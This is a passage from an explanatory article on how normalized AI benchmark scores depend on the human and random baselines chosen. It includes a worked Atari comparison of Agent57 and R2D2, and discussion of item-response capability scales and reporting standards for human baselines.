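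If the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps stayed constant, they would equal about five doublings, or 22 to 23 months at 131 days per doubling. The difference between METR's contractors and maintainers could explain a good part of these gaps if the companies used times from staff who know the code. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A constant difference between newcomers and experienced staff can't explain that growth. Either the advantage of knowing the project increases with task length, or AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

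### Progress that shows under any baseline

If a system's raw score on a fixed test rises, its normalized score also rises under any pair of baselines with a positive span, unless clipping or a cap hides the change. According to Stanford HAI, the best accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, went from under 10% to 38.3% in one year. On OSWorld, it went from about 12% to 66.3%.

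These gains are also large on a scale that doesn't use a human score. On OSWorld, the log-odds of success rose by about 2.7. If they rose by that much each year, AI scores would pass a human score of 81% less than four months after passing one of 65%. The choice of human reference could still decide whether 66.3% counts as human level, but it would have little effect on a forecast several years ahead.

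Researchers can also measure progress across many tests before adding people to the scale. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses benchmark results to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* points out that a score such as 2.54 on this scale has no obvious meaning, and adds human baselines to it. In principle, choosing a different group of people then leaves the models' trend unchanged but moves the human line, and with it the date when the trend crosses that line.

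Weak results can also be independent of the baseline. In METR's November update, AI-designed evaluations had a success rate of zero, which is the lowest possible result whichever human score one chooses. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but that result depends on who the people were and how METR decided which scores were right.

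## How to test and report a normalized score

Anyone who publishes a normalized score can test it by changing the baselines within reasonable limits and checking which conclusions change.

1. Publish every system's raw score on every task, with both baselines next to it.
2. For each baseline, name the source, the number of people or runs, and the conditions, such as practice, time limit and tools.
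3. Recompute the aggregate with at least two lower and two upper baselines that someone could reasonably defend.
4. Leave out one task at a time.
5. Resample the baselines as well as the systems. Draw at random from each system's runs and from the games or people behind each baseline, recompute the aggregate, and repeat this many times.
6. Report which rankings and claims survive.

### Two agents on five Atari games

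The example compares Agent57 with the improved R2D2, an older agent that the same researchers upgraded. The five games are an illustration, so the conclusion doesn't apply to all 57. The ± figures are the published spreads between training runs.

| Game | Random | Tester | Record | Agent57 | Improved R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 300 | 251.2 ± 13.2 | 161.8 ± 99.8 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 790.4 ± 60.1 | 863.9 ± 0.1 |
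| Gopher | 257.6 | 2,412.5 | 355,040 | 117,777 ± 3,108 | 129,736 ± 653 |
| Road Runner | 11.5 | 7,845 | 2,038,100 | 243,026 ± 79,556 | 593,187 ± 88,651 |
| Tutankham | 11.4 | 167.6 | 5,384 | 2,354.9 ± 3,421.4 | 483.8 ± 37.9 |

These scores come from games played under different conditions. The tester's games lasted at most five minutes and the agents' games at most 30, while each record comes from a single game.

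In Bowling, Agent57's score on the tester's scale is (251.2 − 23.1) / (160.7 − 23.1), or 166%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Game | Agent57, tester = 100% | R2D2, tester = 100% | Agent57, record = 100% | R2D2, record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 166% | 101% | 82.4% | 50.1% |
| Breakout | 2,739% | 2,994% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Gopher | 5,454% | 6,009% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
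| Road Runner | 3,102% | 7,572% | 11.9% | 29.1% |
| Tutankham | 1,500% | 302% | 43.6% | 8.8% |
| Mean | 2,592% | 3,396% | 52.5% | 44.9% |
| Median | 2,739% | 2,994% | 43.6% | 36.5% |

R2D2 leads by both mean and median on the tester's scale, and Agent57 leads by both on the record scale. Switching to the records makes Road Runner's span 260 times as wide but only doubles Bowling's, so Bowling's weight relative to Road Runner's increases about 130-fold.

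With the second lower baseline, a player who never scores gets 0%. The means become 2,427% for Agent57 and 3,232% for R2D2 on the tester's scale, and 52.8% and 45.7% on the record scale. In these games, the choice of lower baseline hardly matters, and which agent ranks higher depends on the human reference.

The next table leaves out one game at a time and gives the lead in the mean, in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

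| Game left out | Tester = 100% | Record = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| None | R2D2 by 803 | Agent57 by 7.6 |
| Bowling | R2D2 by 1,021 | Agent57 by 1.4 |
| Breakout | R2D2 by 941 | Agent57 by 11.6 |
| Gopher | R2D2 by 866 | Agent57 by 10.4 |
| Road Runner | Agent57 by 113 | Agent57 by 13.8 |
| Tutankham | R2D2 by 1,304 | Agent57 by 0.8 |

R2D2's lead on the tester's scale comes entirely from Road Runner. Agent57 barely keeps its lead on the record scale if either Bowling or Tutankham is removed. A geometric mean removes the human score from the comparison, but the leader still depends on which games are included. Agent57 leads by 23% on all five games, and R2D2 leads by 16% without Tutankham.

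Resampling the systems properly requires the individual runs. With only averages and spreads, a rough substitute is the standard error of the lead,

(1/5) × √(sum of (spread / span)² / 6)

where the sum covers both agents and all five games, and 6 is the assumed number of runs per agent and game. This gives 219 points on the tester's scale and 6.0 on the record scale. R2D2's lead is therefore 3.7 standard errors and Agent57's only 1.3. Luck between runs is an unlikely explanation for R2D2's lead, yet removing one game reverses it, so a researcher who only resampled the runs would have been far too confident.

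The approximation is poor for Tutankham, where Agent57's spread is larger than its average. Scores in this game can't be negative, so a few very high runs must have raised the average.

Resampling the human baseline would require the tester's scores from the 20 or so episodes of each game, but the reference list gives only one average per game. A cruder test is to halve or double each game's span independently, which produces 32 combinations. R2D2 leads in all 32 on the tester's scale, and Agent57 leads in 28 of 32 on the record scale. Slightly larger errors, by a factor of 2.05 in the least favorable directions, would reverse R2D2's lead. These are large errors, but the Boxing span almost tripled between DeepMind's original list and the current one.

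| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Improved R2D2 is better on average | Fails with records as the reference, or without Road Runner |
| Agent57 is closer to the records on average | Weak, because luck in Tutankham and Bowling could explain the lead |
| Improved R2D2 is better at Breakout, Gopher and Road Runner | Survives, with leads of about three standard errors or more that need no baseline |
| Agent57 beats the tester in all five games | True of its averages, but perhaps not of every Tutankham run |
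| Improved R2D2 beats the tester in all five games | Fails, because it is only 1 point ahead in Bowling, with a spread of 100 |

A fair report of these results would give the scores for each game and name no overall winner.

### Warning signs in a published score

A reader who has only the published score can't run most of these tests, but some problems are visible from outside.

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | What to look for |
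|---|---|---|
| The mean is far above the median | A few tasks supply most of the total | Scores for each task |
| A span is very small | A small error in a baseline changes the score a lot | How often someone measured each baseline |
| "Human-level" appears without a sample size | The human score may come from one person or a lucky few | Who took the test, how many people, and which statistic |
| A baseline changed between versions | Old and new scores are on different scales | Old results recalculated with the new baselines |

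Breakout, for example, has a small span. If the tester had averaged 5 points more, every system's normalized score in that game would be about 15% lower.

When a baseline changes from r and h to r′ and h′, a reader can convert an old score without knowing the raw result:

new z = (old z × (h − r) + r − r′) / (h′ − r′)

With the original Boxing references, 0.1 for random play and 4.3 for a human, an agent that scores 8.5 points has a normalized score of 200%. With the current references, 0.1 and 12.1, the same 8.5 points give 70%, which is below human level.

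A score can be unreliable even when it shows no warning signs. In the five-game example, Agent57's mean on the tester's scale is slightly below its median and R2D2's is only slightly above its own, but the ranking still depends on the human reference.

### Putting systems and tests on one scale

Performance percentiles need no human score, but they require many runs of every algorithm. Item-response models are an alternative that requires less compute. Educators developed them to compare students who had taken different exams.

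Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, estimating every capability and difficulty together from 1,324 scores. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. No model has to take every test, because models that took several tests link those tests to each other.

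The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It converts raw points to the common scale using each benchmark's slope instead of its span. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Ten raw points on WeirdML therefore correspond to about 24 on ARC-AGI, and this ratio comes from AI scores, not human performance.

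The scale still needs two fixed values, because adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fix the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

These anchors distort results less than the baselines of a normalized score do, because they apply once to the whole scale rather than separately to each task. Changing them would shift or stretch all the scores together, but would not change the ranking or the relative size of any two gaps. Ratios of scores are still not meaningful, so a 15% higher score doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

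### What the scale assumes about guessing

The curve runs from 0% to 100%, but random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but their main formula has no term for it. Epoch AI corrects the scores for the ECI before fitting the curve. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the correction rescales scores so that guessing gets zero and, on benchmarks with known errors, the highest achievable score is one. FrontierMath v1 had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers would become 40 / 57, or 70%.

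The ECI thus avoids a human baseline but still normalizes each test with a lower and an upper baseline. The correction also affects which models appear in the index, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. On a four-option test, that range corresponds to raw accuracies between 32.5% and 92.5%, so a raw score of 30% doesn't count toward the four, though it would without the correction.

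The index doesn't distinguish between scores below the chance rate. Epoch AI reports that three older models scored only 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond because they often didn't give their answers in the required format. Corrected for chance, those scores become −16% to −13%. Epoch AI's fitting method raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001, so these models would get the same score as a system that guesses and scores exactly at the chance rate.

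Another option is to put the chance rate into the curve itself. With k options, the expected raw score becomes

1/k + (1 − 1/k) / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Subtracting 1/k and dividing by 1 − 1/k gives the original curve back, so the two approaches agree on average. But a raw score of 23% can now be treated as the result of unlucky guessing, so there is no need to clip it.

### What else it assumes

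A single capability score can't show that a model is strong at one skill and weak at another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. A benchmark collection with more coding tests would favor Claude. In a mean of normalized scores, a small gap between the random and human baselines on a coding test would also favor it.

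The weights also depend on how the tests are divided. Ho and colleagues use one average per benchmark rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves almost doubles its weight. They point out this flaw and suggest fitting individual questions where the data exist.

Ho and colleagues think their method also overestimates the difficulty of new tests that nearly every model fails. Scores on these tests lie on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty hardly changes the expected score.

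Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but it favors models tested in many settings, just as reporting the best of several prompts does. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for every model except the two anchors, which have none by definition.

### Placing people on the scale

To make the capability scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues convert them to METR's time horizons. The conversion fits well (an R² of 0.85), but the result again depends on whose working time METR measured. In 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data, treating each group as another model. The table lists the scores used for each group.

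| Group | Capability | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

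The strongest model in the data, GPT-5, scored 2.81. The lab forecast that AI would match the top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

The human evidence is much weaker than that interval suggests. The top-performer level is based on the best GeoBench player and the MATH score of one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist. The generalists' MATH score also comes from a single doctoral student. Both MATH scores cover all difficulty levels, but the lab uses them only for the hardest level, where people would presumably score lower. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so misplacing a human group by half a unit would move a forecast by about 11 months.

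The generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, so their chance-corrected score is −4.1%. On the uncorrected curve, 21.9% looks like modest ability.

The choice of tests can change even the order of the groups. When the lab used all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Most of the average human's scores came from common-sense tests, which were easy for people but had been hard for AI models, while generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests. The lab therefore removed eight benchmarks, keeping mainly technical and scientific ones. The resulting order looks sensible, but it isn't independent evidence that the scale works for people, because the lab removed those benchmarks after the full set produced the wrong order.

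A follow-up from the same lab fits four skills instead of one and starts each curve at the chance rate. It also assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, because only 6% of the possible scores were available, which wasn't enough to fit the model without extra assumptions. To test that assumption, researchers would have to give every group the same easy and hard tests.

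### Reporting standards and whether developers follow them

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes a grading scheme with 28 criteria. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets in full and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum. For example, a report gets half a point if it gives the size and qualifications of the human sample but not how the evaluators recruited it.

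Reporting a suitable summary statistic for the human score earns half a point. Full credit also requires reporting a measure of uncertainty and any important differences between the human test and the AI test, among other things. The developer's own report must include all of this, even if an earlier paper already published it, so a developer who quotes only the human average from a benchmark paper would lose points.

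The uncertainty requirement is especially useful for normalized scores. The standard includes an invented example in which experts have a mean score of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. With zero as the lower baseline, a model that scored 60% would be at 97% of expert level using the mean, but anywhere from 83% to 116% using values within the interval. However, the standard grades only the reporting, so a baseline from three badly chosen experts could receive full marks if the developer described it completely.

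*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers AI evaluations of every kind. It reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and lists pilot tests and baselines among the things evaluators should document before the main test. Its system fills in as much of each card as it can from existing databases, because developers have rarely adopted forms they have to complete by hand.

The resulting audit covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results:

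- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the system looks for.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

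Developers' own reports were the least complete. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, developers filled in 0.0% of the reproducibility fields and outside parties filled in 16.6%.

None of these figures counts human baselines separately, so they are only indirect evidence of whether developers describe those baselines properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a trial of its grading on existing model reports, but the trial was meant to improve the wording and check that graders agreed, not to measure compliance. The paper also cites earlier work that found model reports often leave out human comparisons even when these would be highly relevant. Together with the gaps that Wei and colleagues found in published human baselines with their checklist, this suggests that compliance is poor. Measuring it directly would require grading a large sample of recent model reports on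 the human-baseline criteria alone.
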